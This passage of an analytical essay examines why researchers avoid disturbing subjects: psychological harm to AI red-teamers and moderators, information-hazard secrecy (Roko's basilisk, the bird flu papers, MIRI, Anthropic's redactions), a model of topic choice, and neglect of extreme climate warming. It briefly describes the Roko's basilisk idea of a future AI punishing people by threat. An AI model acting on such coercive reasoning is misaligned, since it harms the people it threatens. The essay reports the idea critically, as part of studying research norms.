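*When Testing AI Tests Us* argues, mostly by analogy, that studying disturbing material can do lasting harm. American veterans who killed someone in war have more symptoms of PTSD than other veterans, even after researchers allow for how much violence each group saw. Slaughterhouse workers have higher rates of depression and anxiety. Actors who played depressed or dying patients to help train medical students developed some of the symptoms they were acting. But the veterans and slaughterhouse workers actually killed, so their symptoms are weak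 evidence about people who type requests to a chatbot.

The closest comparison is a virtual reality experiment in which volunteers gave electric shocks to a computer-generated woman whenever she got an answer wrong. They showed signs of stress even though they knew she didn't exist. When they communicated with her only by text, the stress was weaker but still measurable. Most conversations with a chatbot resemble the text version. However, we can't infer from a single laboratory session how someone would feel after a year of similar work.

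Neither paper measured how common psychological harm is among red-teamers. Gillespie and colleagues say that their essay isn't based on any particular empirical study and that little research exists. *When Testing AI Tests Us* supports its analogies with interviews and press reports in which red-teamers describe nightmares, guilt and intrusive thoughts. These accounts are good evidence that some red-teamers suffer, but they don't show how many. The two papers also share an author and both rely on *AURA*, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

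Some evidence points the other way. When Anthropic asked the crowdworkers who attacked its early chatbots about their wellbeing, they said they felt positive about the task. But people who choose such work for a short time may not resemble those who do it every day. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) described psychological research on red-teamers' mental health as limited. An employer could add to it by giving the ProQOL or CORE-10 questionnaire to red-teamers, to moderators who see the same kinds of material and to software testers who see none of it.

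### Do the protections work?

Employers and researchers have suggested many ways to make this work more bearable. Few of the suggestions come with evidence from a trial.

The most natural way to protect researchers is to let them choose their tasks. Gillespie and colleagues mention letting testers opt out or pick topics they feel able to handle. The interviews partly support this. Extremism researchers thought that control over their work protected them, and researchers at Bath who had little say over their topics found the work harder. But researchers who have control are also often senior, with secure jobs, which might protect them anyway.

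Letting testers refuse topics could also create the gap that this kind of testing is meant to prevent. Suppose ten testers can each refuse one topic, and eight of them refuse child abuse. The team is happier, but the other two now do all the testing on that subject and see the material every day. If Spence and DeMarco's figures are a guide, daily exposure does the most damage. A manager who offers choice therefore has to track which topics people refuse and recruit testers who are willing to cover them.

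Rotation might deal with this by sharing out the worst material. Spence and DeMarco recommend it, along with compulsory breaks, but they didn't test either. *When Testing AI Tests Us* recommends giving red-teamers a mix of projects, based on advice for social workers. But a tester who changes subject every month has less time to become good at any one subject.

Talking to colleagues or a trained supervisor is popular with researchers, but the evidence for it is weak. In Bennett and colleagues' survey, 13% had received clinical supervision, in which a professional helps them cope with the work emotionally, and 23% wanted it. Researchers who had trained in managing their own wellbeing got more satisfaction from their work but had no less secondary traumatic stress. By contrast, Spence and DeMarco found that moderators who used their company's wellbeing service had less secondary trauma but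 about the same general distress. Neither study assigned people to receive support, so those who sought it may have differed from the start.

Cost seems to be only one obstacle to getting support. Of the researchers in the British survey who had applied for a mental health grant, 87% had never included money for their own support. Most of them said it hadn't occurred to them, though 44% thought funders would refuse to pay. Support also has to be something people will use. Gillespie and colleagues criticise organisers who concluded that a red-teaming event was safe because nobody visited the therapists on call. People may stay away because they are ashamed or think their employer will find out.

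Resilience programmes such as TaskUs's are hard to evaluate without a comparison group. Savio and colleagues, who work for the company, suggest that the training probably helped to keep secondary traumatic stress from rising, but nobody knows whether stress would have risen without it. They argue that it would be unethical to deny some moderators a protection they need, but this assumes that the programme works, which is what a trial would test. The company could compare two versions of the programme, as Savio and colleagues suggest, or introduce it in different offices at different times.

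Changing how images look has better support. Savio and colleagues describe several studies in which blurring or filtering images reduced moderators' negative feelings without making them less efficient. In one of these, from 2019, Sowmya Karunakaran and Rashmi Ramakrishnan tested the idea on people doing real moderation work. Showing images in greyscale reduced the emotional impact, but full blurring made the job difficult. Altering images is easy and useful for AI researchers who study them, but it doesn't help people who read text or reduce the effort a red-teamer puts into imagining a request.

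In another study that Savio and colleagues describe, moderators looked at cute or awe-inspiring pictures during their breaks, but those with more than two years' experience reported more stress rather than less.

The most complete protection would be to let machines do the testing. Language models can already write attacks on other models without the distress a person might feel when imagining being a trafficker. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) ran its attacks in simulations with no human participants, but warns that people who review the output of automated testing see much the same material as those who test by hand. It gives no measurements of this, but a program that produces 50,000 harmful replies in a day could leave its reviewers with more to read than before.

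If a second model grades the replies and people check only a small sample, they should see far less disturbing material. Gillespie and colleagues doubted in 2024 that companies could ever fully automate such judgements, but AI systems have improved a great deal since. *When Testing AI Tests Us* raises a more lasting worry, that automated tests may miss the strangest and most extreme material because they have few examples to learn from, which would leave that material to people. Fewer people would then do the work, but each might see worse things. Automation would also spare people the acting that red-teaming involves, so a study comparing reviewers with red-teamers could show how much the acting matters.

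### When somebody else does the looking

Companies can also protect their researchers by paying other people to look at the material. Gillespie and colleagues report that companies are increasingly moving red-teaming from employees to outside suppliers, often overseas, as social media companies did with moderation. In the TaskUs study, 97% of the moderators were in Southeast Asia or India. Anthropic's early red-teaming used several hundred crowdworkers, who attacked the chatbot and judged its replies.

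Hiring contractors to read disturbing material can hide the effect of emotional cost on research. Imagine that two researchers at an AI company want to know how often a model encourages self-harm. Someone has to read 10,000 replies, and both researchers would rather drop the project than do it themselves. Through a supplier, the company hires 20 contractors, who each read 500 replies and send back scores for the researchers to analyse. If five contractors find the work unbearable and quit, the supplier replaces them, and the researchers still publish on time.

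The company's publications would show no sign of reluctance, and a survey of its researchers would find them in good health. The distress was real and led people to leave, but those who left had no influence over the research agenda. So we can't infer from a steady supply of papers that a subject is easy to bear, or from high distress among the people who read the material that the subject will be neglected.

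Universities do something similar on a smaller scale. Bennett and colleagues expect that junior staff do most of the interviewing and analysis in mental health research, while the senior academic who chose the topic may never meet a participant. One study in Valjee and colleagues' review had postgraduates with no training in data analysis code interviews on a sensitive subject quickly to meet the project's deadlines. According to another, researchers on insecure contracts may hide their distress in case their manager takes them off the project and they lose the income. These researchers stay because they need the money, so we can infer little about how they feel from the fact that they stay.

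Contractors are in an even weaker position. They often sign agreements that forbid them to discuss their work, and many get no health insurance from the companies that benefit from it. They may also notice problems that nobody asked them to look for and have nowhere to record them. For example, their spreadsheet might have a column for self-harm but none for a chatbot that flatters delusional users. Outsourcing could therefore influence research, because the people who decide what to study next no longer read the chatbot's replies. Researchers could check this by asking contractors what they have noticed and comparing their answers with the company's list of known harms.

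Outsourcing also requires money and a supplier that can legally handle the material. A large AI company can usually find both for hateful or violent text. A doctoral student who wants to study the same text will probably have to read it alone. Distress is therefore more likely to affect the choice of topic in a university than in a company.

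## Information-hazard norms and the limits they set on research

Some researchers can bear to study a dangerous subject but withhold their results because somebody could use them to do harm. Others don't study the subject at all, for the same reason. Few papers appear in either case, so both choices can look like emotional avoidance. The evidence comes mostly from case histories and organisations' accounts of their own policies, which record what people did and the reasons they gave, but rarely how they felt.

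### When true information does harm

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it. His typology has more than thirty kinds of hazard, and a few of them bear directly on what researchers choose to study.

A data hazard comes from specific facts, such as the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, because a skilled person can sometimes work out the details from it, or just from learning that someone else has succeeded. An attention hazard can arise even from information that anyone could look up. An attacker has to search through countless ways to do harm to find the effective ones, and experts who publicly discuss the worst weaknesses shorten that search. Lewis, Millett and colleagues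 (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, report that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own bioterror programme.

Information can also hurt the person who learns it, which Bostrom calls a psychological reaction hazard. He imagines a dying woman whose son has died in a distant war. If the letter with the news arrives late, she dies in peace. Fear of such pain may also keep people from taking the test for Huntington's disease. Unlike these people, who choose only for themselves, a researcher who suppresses a horrifying scenario decides what everyone else can know. Bostrom adds that a vivid description can trigger mental states that a dry one would not, so dry writing may sometimes be enough to avoid the harm.

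Another of his hazards concerns reputation. Some subjects attract cranks, and able academics may avoid those subjects for fear of looking like cranks. Or they may keep working on them but use advanced mathematics or expensive equipment that cranks can't easily imitate, even when a simpler method would teach them more. The number of papers might not fall in that case, but they would be less useful.

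Bostrom didn't try to estimate how common or serious information hazards are. He thought the best response was often to carry on as if the hazard didn't exist, because the benefits of information can far outweigh the harm.

### How a norm changes what people study

The simplest effect of a secrecy norm is that researchers withhold their results. Only a few people then have the knowledge, and nobody else can check it or build on it.

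An information-hazard norm can also stop projects before they start. Someone who doesn't expect to publish has less reason to do the work, particularly at a university, since "tenure is seldom granted for papers the authors refrain from publishing", as Lewis and colleagues put it. Some people may also avoid a line of research because they think dangerous information is safest if no one discovers it, an option Bostrom lists as an alternative to censorship.

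Withholding research also makes it hard for newcomers to know what has been studied. Suppose a student wants to write a thesis on how an AI system might help with some kind of attack, and finds no papers. A company may have solved the problem and told only the government, several teams may have tried and failed, or nobody may have looked. The student should respond differently in each case, but can't tell which is true. Anyone who counts published papers to estimate how much research has been done on biological risk has the same problem.

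### Roko's basilisk

The best-known attempt to suppress an idea about AI took place on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI. According to the Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk*, a user called Roko argued in July 2010 that a powerful future AI might punish people who had known it could exist but hadn't helped create it. Just hearing the argument supposedly put a reader at risk, so people named it after the basilisk, a mythical reptile that kills with a glance.

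Roko mentioned that the idea had given one person at the Singularity Institute (later MIRI) terrible nightmares. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, responded angrily, deleted the post and its discussion, and banned the subject for several years. He wrote at the time that he wanted to spare people the nightmares and avoid giving any future AI a motive to carry out such a threat.

Yudkowsky was trying to prevent distress as well as danger, and it's hard to say how much each mattered to him. He later explained that he had never thought Roko's argument was right. He had worried that some other version of it might work, and he saw no benefit to anyone in reading about it, so even a tiny chance of harm was enough reason to delete it. That reasoning is sound if the benefit is zero. But other users had pointed out that an AI would gain nothing by punishing people once it existed, and Yudkowsky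 deleted that reassuring reply along with the argument. In 2014 he reluctantly gave an objection of his own, but he withheld others in case the first had a flaw.

The ban also failed to contain the idea, which other websites spread because it was forbidden. Many outsiders took the ban as proof that LessWrong's users believed the argument. Most users had rejected it, but the ban kept them from explaining what they did think. A blog post titled *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* uses the story against Yudkowsky when discussing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote and published fifteen years after the ban.

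The Alignment Forum article warns against drawing strong conclusions from one unusual incident. If the ban has had a lasting effect on research, I expect it came through reputation. Someone who studies how AI systems might make threats, or other risks of extreme suffering, may now face jokes about the basilisk. This reputational effect is closer to Bostrom's worry about cranks than to fear of the idea itself.

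### The bird flu papers

Biologists have had similar arguments with more at stake. In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made H5N1 bird flu contagious between mammals. Another virologist, Yoshihiro Kawaoka, reached the same general conclusion with a different experiment. H5N1 rarely infects people, but by 2018 it had killed 454 of the 860 people with confirmed infections. A US government advisory board recommended against publishing the two papers, and influenza researchers paused such work.

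Opponents thought publishing the papers would make it much easier for someone to create a dangerous strain. Supporters said people who monitor bird flu needed to know which mutations to look for. The papers came out in 2012, but Lewis and colleagues consider the argument largely unresolved. The pause mostly ended, and new policies required officials to vet such proposals before funding them.

Vetting proposals affects the research agenda more than censoring results does, because rejecting a proposal may prevent anyone from making the discovery. Lewis and colleagues want scientists to predict, before starting a project, whether it will produce dangerous information, and to consider how much that information would help well-meaning and malicious people. Scientists should then release the results in whatever way puts malicious people at the greatest disadvantage. A late attempt at secrecy can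 be worse than none, because the public row draws attention to the result.

Caution can also backfire. In 2013 scientists reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently couldn't neutralise, and with the journal's agreement they kept its genetic sequence private. This severely limited how many research groups could work on a treatment. It also made the scientists' mistake harder to find, since other laboratories discovered that an existing antitoxin worked only when they eventually got samples.

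Lewis and colleagues also mention stories of researchers who threw out their virus stocks after a surprising and possibly dangerous result, and published nothing. We can't tell from these stories whether the researchers weighed the risks calmly or were horrified.

### MIRI's closed rooms

In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results private unless it specifically decided to release them. MIRI's *2018 Update*, written mainly in the voice of Nate Soares, who led the institute, explains that it is hard to predict whether a better understanding of AI will also help people build more powerful systems. Soares compares this with probability theory, which was central to the discovery of machine learning even though an engineer can build a program that recognises cats without thinking much about probability.

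Another of MIRI's reasons for secrecy was that worry inhibited its researchers' thinking. Many would "flinch away from having insights" if they hadn't had time to consider whether those insights could help people build dangerous AI. They reported thinking more freely in closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. They flinched because of what their ideas might lead to, unlike Wentworth's imaginary researcher Carol, who flinches because she can't see where to start. If these reports are right, secrecy made a risky subject easier to think about. But they come from people defending the policy, and MIRI didn't compare its researchers with a similar group working in the open.

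MIRI expected substantial drawbacks. It would have more trouble recruiting and assessing researchers, outsiders could give it less feedback, and donors would struggle to judge whether its work deserved funding.

MIRI's research went on. Its *2018 in review* (2019) reported a net gain of three research staff since the previous fundraiser and said that research had "continued apace". According to MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), most of its research was still private by default, and its spending that year was slightly above $7.4 million, more than the $6.8 million it had expected, largely because of the pandemic.

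But MIRI's main private programme had "largely failed". Soares didn't know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the theory, and outsiders had seen too little of the work to help him find out. A newcomer with a similar idea could learn that MIRI had failed but not exactly what it had tried. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee gave the personal view that a research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing.

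In 2023 MIRI began to prioritize policy and public communication over research, though it continued its alignment research. It had become less hopeful that anyone would find technical solutions in time, and the public had been more receptive to its warnings than it expected.

### What Anthropic withheld and published in 2026

AI companies now face similar decisions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had access to a lot of private data, but Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that such information "could accelerate other AI developers".

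That reason could be about safety, business or both. If rapid AI progress is dangerous, information that speeds it up is dangerous too, but it is also valuable to Anthropic's competitors. Bostrom's typology lists dangerous technical progress and knowledge that strengthens a rival as separate hazards, and a single redaction can guard against both.

METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. Private access also allowed METR to disagree with the company in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

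Anthropic has also had to decide how to handle flaws its models find in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data and messages secure. Its July 2026 paper, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, before publishing it. Willison (2026) quotes an argument that there could be no better time for AI to become good at finding such flaws, because experts are still choosing the standards that will replace today's.

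A flaw in a system that people already rely on would be harder to handle than one in a proposal like HAWK, which experts can change or drop before anyone depends on it. Replacing a system in use takes time, and attackers could use a published method in the meantime. Even announcing that the flaw exists would carry some risk, since attackers would then know there was something to find. But giving up the research could leave defenders unaware of flaws that attackers later find.

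### The case for keeping quiet

The best argument for secrecy is that a laboratory can publish a withheld result later but can't take back a published one. When the worst outcome is a pandemic, some delay and duplicated work are worth accepting to avoid an irreversible mistake.

Secrecy can also help when the information isn't hard to discover. Lewis and colleagues point out that a few sophisticated attackers would probably find it on their own, so sharing it with defenders adds little risk. But if there are many unskilled attackers, most of them may be unable to make even an easy discovery.

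Leaving each team to decide whether to publish is risky even if every team is careful. Suppose ten teams independently make the same dangerous discovery, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding it is safe to publish. The chance that at least one of them publishes is about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A shared rule that teams consult one another first could prevent many of these mistakes. A norm of caution also partly corrects for scientists' strong career reasons to publish, and for the bias Bostrom suspects they have towards thinking their own field deserves support.

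Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that people with access to secrets gain status and power from them, so they have an interest in secrecy. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a secret is necessary or just benefits the people keeping it. Letting an independent reviewer see the evidence, as Anthropic did with METR, reduces this problem without making the secret public.

The case for secrecy seems strongest for detailed instructions and for flaws in systems that people can't quickly replace. It was weaker for the botulinum toxin, because other scientists needed the data to find out how dangerous the toxin was. It was weaker still for Roko's basilisk, because readers needed to see the objections to it.

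### Telling secrecy from aversion

Even well-founded norms against sharing hazardous information can give researchers a respectable reason to avoid subjects that upset them. A biologist who can't stand thinking about engineered plagues can call the subject an information hazard, and colleagues who respect the norm won't press for details.

The biologist may also be sincere. Research on the affect heuristic suggests that people judge risks partly by how they feel, so a revolting subject may seem more dangerous to publish than a dull one that is just as easy to misuse. Lewis and colleagues advise scientists to treat uncertainty about a hazard as a reason for caution, which is sensible but leaves room for feelings to influence the decision.

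Comparing private work with publication is one way to tell secrecy from aversion. If secrecy explains a shortage of papers, publication should fall while private work continues, whereas aversion should reduce both. For example, 20 people studying a subject might publish ten papers one year and only two a year five years later. Secrecy is a plausible explanation if all 20 are still working on it, but if only five are left, something has probably driven the others away.

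By this test, MIRI looks like a case of secrecy, since it kept hiring and spending after it stopped publishing most of its work. Cryptography would be a useful comparison for more disturbing subjects, because its findings can be very dangerous but disgust few people. If researchers abandon gruesome subjects but keep studying equally hazardous cryptography in private, concern about misuse can't fully explain the difference.

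The test can't distinguish aversion from a deliberate decision to stop. During the H5N1 pause, researchers halted experiments as well as papers, but they did so by agreement. Checking whether people who give up dangerous experiments still work on safer parts of the subject, such as vaccines or disease surveillance, would help separate the two. Someone who can't bear to think about a pandemic might avoid that work too, while someone worried only about misuse would have little reason to.

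Researchers may also leave work unpublished for reasons unrelated to information hazards. A company may be protecting a trade secret, a project may have failed, or a scientist may fear for their reputation. Offering anonymous publication would help identify work withheld for the last reason.

The main difficulty is that outsiders rarely know how much private work there is. A funder could ask the organisations it supports how many people worked on each subject in the past year, including those who published nothing. It might have to keep the answers confidential, since a list of the subjects with the most secret research could show attackers where to look.

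## How individual reluctance could leave a gap in a field

A funder with a complete list of published and secret work might still find that hardly anyone studies a particular disturbing subject. Dread or disgust may be part of the reason, but the reluctance of some researchers may not be enough to explain the gap, because other people may do the work instead. A simple model helps to show how much reluctance a field can have before a gap appears.

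### A model of topic choice

Suppose a researcher gives every possible subject a score:

score = expected value + career reward + personal fit − emotional cost

Expected value is how much good the researcher thinks the work would do. Career reward includes pay, jobs and publications. Personal fit includes skills and interests. The researcher picks the subject with the highest score. The points have no natural unit, so only their relative sizes matter.

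Suppose that many researchers are choosing between testing whether chatbots encourage self-harm and testing whether they give bad tax advice. The two subjects have equal merit, but some researchers prefer one because of their skills or tastes. Let d be the number of points by which a researcher prefers the self-harm work, ignoring its emotional cost. Across all the researchers, d follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10, so about two thirds of them have a preference of less than 10 points in either direction.

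If the self-harm work has an emotional cost of c points, only people whose d is greater than c will choose it. Their share is

share = 1 − Φ(c / 10)

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With a cost of 5 points, for example, the share is 1 − Φ(0.5), or about 31%.

| Emotional cost of the self-harm work | Share of researchers who choose it |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
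| 5 points for everyone | 31% |
| 10 points for everyone | 16% |
| 4 points for everyone | 34% |
| 20 points for a fifth of people, none for the rest | 40% |

The average emotional cost is the same in the last two rows, but fewer researchers choose the self-harm work when everyone bears a small cost than when a fifth of them bear a large one. A cost of 20 points deters nearly everyone in the affected fifth, but half of them would have chosen tax advice anyway, so the loss can't exceed 10% of all researchers. A cost of 4 points deters the many researchers who only slightly preferred the self-harm work. Mild distaste throughout a field could therefore keep more researchers away from a subject than severe distress in a minority.

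If the disturbing subject is much more attractive in other ways, a large emotional cost for some researchers deters more people than a small one for everyone. When the subject has an advantage of 20 points and no emotional cost, 98% of researchers choose it. An emotional cost of 4 points for everyone only reduces that to 95%, because few people were close to choosing the other subject. A cost of 20 points for a fifth of them reduces it to 88%.

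The results also depend on how much people's other preferences vary. If the standard deviation is 20 instead of 10, 40% of researchers still choose the disturbing subject despite a reluctance of 5 points. If it is 2, fewer than 1% do. Reluctance should therefore matter most when the alternatives need the same skills and lead to the same jobs, because a researcher then gives up very little by choosing the more pleasant one.

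### When a small gap grows

So far, each researcher has chosen without regard to what the others do. In practice, a student who picks an unpopular subject may struggle to find a supervisor, a dataset or a reviewer who understands the work. Suppose the career reward falls by 1 point for every 5 percentage points by which the subject's share is below 50%. An emotional cost of 5 points first reduces the share to 31%. The career reward then falls by nearly 4 points, which drives more people away and lowers the reward again, until the share settles at about 10%.

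But an unpopular subject can also be a good career move, because nobody has done the easy work yet. A researcher who mainly wants to do good might see a neglected subject as more valuable too. If the career reward rises by 1 point for every 5 percentage points the share falls, the same emotional cost leaves the share at about 39%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the same reluctance could leave a large gap or a small one, depending on how the field treats the few people who stay.

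The model also shows why we can't infer researchers' feelings from how many of them study a subject. A subject ends up with the same 31% of researchers if its emotional cost is 5 points, if its career reward is 5 points lower, or if researchers believe it is worth 5 points less.

### When money is scarcer than people

Reluctance matters less when a field has more willing researchers than jobs. Suppose 100 people want to do safety research, but a funder can pay for only ten jobs testing how AI models respond to self-harm and ten testing their tax advice. If the emotional strain of the self-harm work leaves only 16 people who prefer it, the funder can still fill all ten of those jobs. If greater strain leaves only seven, the other three jobs might still go to people who couldn't get one testing tax advice.

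The field would lose some talent, since the funder would be choosing the best ten of 16 people instead of the best ten of 50. But the number of researchers would be the same, and the number of papers might be too. To increase the amount of work on self-harm, the funder would have to pay for more posts. Counselling for the researchers would make little difference, and the funder's feelings would affect the amount of work more than theirs would.

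If researchers are scarce, a funder can try to attract them with better pay or more secure jobs. When distress lowers the disturbing subject's appeal by 4 points for everyone, the subject needs 4 extra points of career reward to get back to 50%. When distress lowers it by 20 points for a fifth of people, about 3 extra points are enough, because the extra reward attracts people who don't mind the subject. But fewer than 2% of the subject's researchers would then come from the affected fifth. That could be a loss if their distress comes from having experienced the harm and they know things about it that their colleagues don't.

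### What it costs to change a scientist's subject

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund medical research, usually let scientists propose almost any project. They also issue "requests for applications", which set money aside for a particular topic. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used these requests to estimate how much money it takes to get a scientist to change topics.

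Myers, an economist at Harvard, measured how closely each request resembled a scientist's earlier papers, using an algorithm that gives high scores to documents that share rare terms. He then looked at which scientists applied. A large sum also attracts competitors, which may put some applicants off, so he estimated how much competition each scientist would expect. In his lecture slides, *The Economics of Science* (2024), Myers notes that without this step scientists would have seemed far less responsive to money than they are.

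Scientists still weren't very responsive to funding. According to the working-paper abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), moving a scientist by one standard deviation on the similarity scale took a fourfold increase in funds, or about an extra $1 million a year. Put another way, 10% more expected funding changed a scientist's direction by only about 1%.

One standard deviation is a small change. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine on monkeys. The obvious next project might be a dengue vaccine for monkeys. A project one standard deviation further away would be something like a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV, which most people would consider much the same job.

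Similarity to earlier work had far more influence than money on whether scientists applied. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

None of this shows that the scientists disliked the new topics, because Myers's estimate of switching costs combines their preferences with equipment and expertise. A single piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000, and a specialist has to learn a lot before being useful in another field. But NIH staff told Myers that they use these requests to fill "portfolio gaps", meaning topics on which they had no active grants, so scientists may already have liked these topics less.

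If switching subjects is generally this hard, distress probably influences students' choice of subject more than professors'. A student who finds child abuse research upsetting can easily choose another subject. A professor with 20 years of publications on child abuse would give up far more by switching, and so may stay despite being just as upset. This could help explain why so few of the distressed researchers Brance and Pearson interviewed had changed subject.

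A gap could outlast the feelings that caused it. If a generation of students avoids a subject, later improvements in counselling or legal protection won't easily draw them to it once they are professors. But Myers found that scientists who won the targeted grants kept working in the new direction, so a funder may not have to pay them extra forever. The published paper also suggests that targeted grants attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

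Moving an AI researcher to a new subject may cost less than moving a virologist. Someone who tests chatbots for bad tax advice can use much the same software to test whether they encourage self-harm. That would make such a move easier to fund, but it would also help researchers leave subjects they find unpleasant.

Employers could use job offers to estimate how much extra pay would make up for the unpleasantness of the work. Myers describes a study in which the economist Scott Stern compared job offers made to the same scientist, so that differences in ability couldn't distort the results. Stern found that jobs with more freedom to do science paid less. An AI company could offer the same applicants a choice between working with disturbing and harmless test material at various salaries. If half of them needed an extra $15,000 to accept the disturbing work, that would be a reasonable estimate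 for a typical applicant, provided the two jobs were equally good for their careers.

### Why climate scientists say little about extreme warming

Climate change is one of the few subjects where researchers have compared the attention a danger gets with its probability. In *Betting on the best case*, Jehn, Schneider and colleagues (2021) searched for every mention of a temperature, such as "3 °C", in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate science for governments. They compared the results with an estimate of how likely each amount of warming would be at a given concentration of carbon dioxide.

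At 700 parts per million, a level many scenarios exceed by 2100, warming of 3 °C or more had a probability of about two thirds but received just over 10% of the mentions. Warming of 6 °C or more had a probability of 10% and received less than 1%. Over half of the mentions were of 1.5 °C.

Climate science looks like a field that avoids its worst scenarios, but the mismatch between attention and probability is much smaller if people emit less. In 2018 the IPCC published a special report on 1.5 °C of warming at governments' request. If that report is excluded, attention and probability roughly match at 550 parts per million, the concentration Jehn and colleagues expected if governments carried out their stated policies. So whether scientists neglected extreme warming depends partly on how much they should have trusted governments to carry out those policies.

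Counting mentions of temperatures is also a crude way to measure research. One of the reports mentions 8 °C three times, but two of those mentions concern local warming in the Arctic and the temperature that suits salmon. Such errors would understate the neglect of extreme global warming. A critic in an online discussion of *Betting on the best case* made a more serious objection, which implies that the count could exaggerate the neglect. The critic argued that almost all studies of the effects of climate change compare a scenario of very high emissions, called RCP8.5, with a scenario of low ones. A paper could therefore examine extreme warming in detail without mentioning "4 °C".

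Even so, the objection probably doesn't explain the whole gap. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) points out that the IPCC itself has noted how few studies estimate the total worldwide damage from warming of 3 °C or more. The paper calls climate catastrophe "a dangerously underexplored topic" and argues for more work on famine, war and the collapse of societies. It cites the count by Jehn and colleagues, which Luke Kemp also worked on, so the two papers aren't independent evidence of neglect.

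Both teams suggest that scientists have concentrated on 1.5 °C and 2 °C of warming because governments adopted those limits as goals. Kemp and colleagues add that complicated disasters are harder to study. For example, a cyclone might cut off a city's electricity just before a deadly heatwave, and a scientist who studies only one of these events would underestimate the harm. Neither team asked climate scientists how they felt about extreme warming.

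The timing fits the political explanation. *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures*, a follow-up by Jehn, Kemp and colleagues, found that the shift toward lower temperatures began with the IPCC's fifth assessment, published in 2013 and 2014. Governments had formally adopted the 2 °C goal in 2010. Dread of extreme warming presumably didn't begin in those years, so it can't easily explain the timing.

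### Scientists who don't want to sound alarmist

Jehn and Kemp also blame what Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, in *Climate change prediction* (2013), call "erring on the side of least drama". They argue that scientists value calm and restraint so highly that they demand more evidence for alarming conclusions than for reassuring ones. Dramatic findings provoke emotion, which most scientists feel is inappropriate, so they treat these findings with extra suspicion.

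A scientist could study melting ice sheets for 20 years without feeling distress and still publish a cautious estimate to avoid looking hysterical. This kind of caution is different from being too frightened to study a subject.

Brysse and colleagues compared several of the IPCC's predictions with what happened. In 2001 the IPCC predicted that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year on average, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. The IPCC's first report overestimated both warming and sea level, but the predictions in its later reports were mostly accurate or too low.

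The team also interviewed ozone and ice-sheet scientists between 2008 and 2011. Some remembered NASA scientists warning in 1992 that a hole in the ozone layer might open over the Arctic that spring. The winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused NASA of causing panic, and a spokesman said the agency wouldn't issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told the team that many climate scientists' best guesses were bleaker than those in IPCC reports.

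Before the IPCC's 2007 report, satellites and other observations showed parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet changing much faster than computer models had predicted. The scientists writing it didn't trust the models, so they left out any future acceleration in ice flow and predicted a sea-level rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates as high as two metres.

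RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, isn't convinced that drama had much to do with it and argues that the examples show a preference for numbers over qualitative reasoning. That explanation fits the 2007 report well, since its authors included the processes they could calculate and left out the one they couldn't. However, even without a better model, they could have presented their range as a probable minimum, an option that Brysse and colleagues say they considered.

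Fear of attack is another explanation for scientists' caution. Climate scientists have good reason to be careful after years of accusations from sceptics and the fossil fuel industry. Brysse and colleagues think this contributed, but they point to similar caution among geologists in the 1980s, many of whom resisted the idea that a meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs even though they had no industry or political party to fear. One palaeontologist wrote that his colleagues would prefer whichever explanation satisfied "the principle of minimum astonishment".

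The dinosaur debate helps rule out political pressure as the only cause, but it doesn't show that emotion was responsible. Geologists had a century of successful explanations based on slow change, so they could reasonably demand strong evidence for a sudden catastrophe. Brysse and colleagues infer the role of emotion from the values of science and from what scientists said about their profession. They didn't measure anyone's feelings or select their cases at random.

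In the model of topic choice, a scientist who thinks colleagues will sneer at alarming results would expect less career reward from such work. Better support for distressed researchers wouldn't solve that problem. A journal might help more by asking every author for a worst plausible estimate as well as a best guess, so that nobody has to volunteer the worst one.

### Do stigmatised diseases get less money?

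Medicine seems a good place to look for the effects of disgust and shame, because officials can estimate how much harm each disease does. In 1999 Cary Gross and colleagues compared the NIH's spending on 29 diseases and conditions with several measures of that harm. Spending correlated at 0.62 with the healthy years people lost to each disease through illness and early death. That measure accounts for nearly 40% of the variation in spending, so other factors could also have had a large influence.

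AIDS received more than its share of funding by these measures, although it was one of the most stigmatised diseases in the world. Chronic lung disease received less than its share. Stigma could be the reason, since many people blame patients for smoking, but then AIDS should have been short of money too. Stomach ulcers also received relatively little, and they carry hardly any stigma. By then, doctors could cure most ulcers with antibiotics, which was a good reason to spend the money elsewhere.

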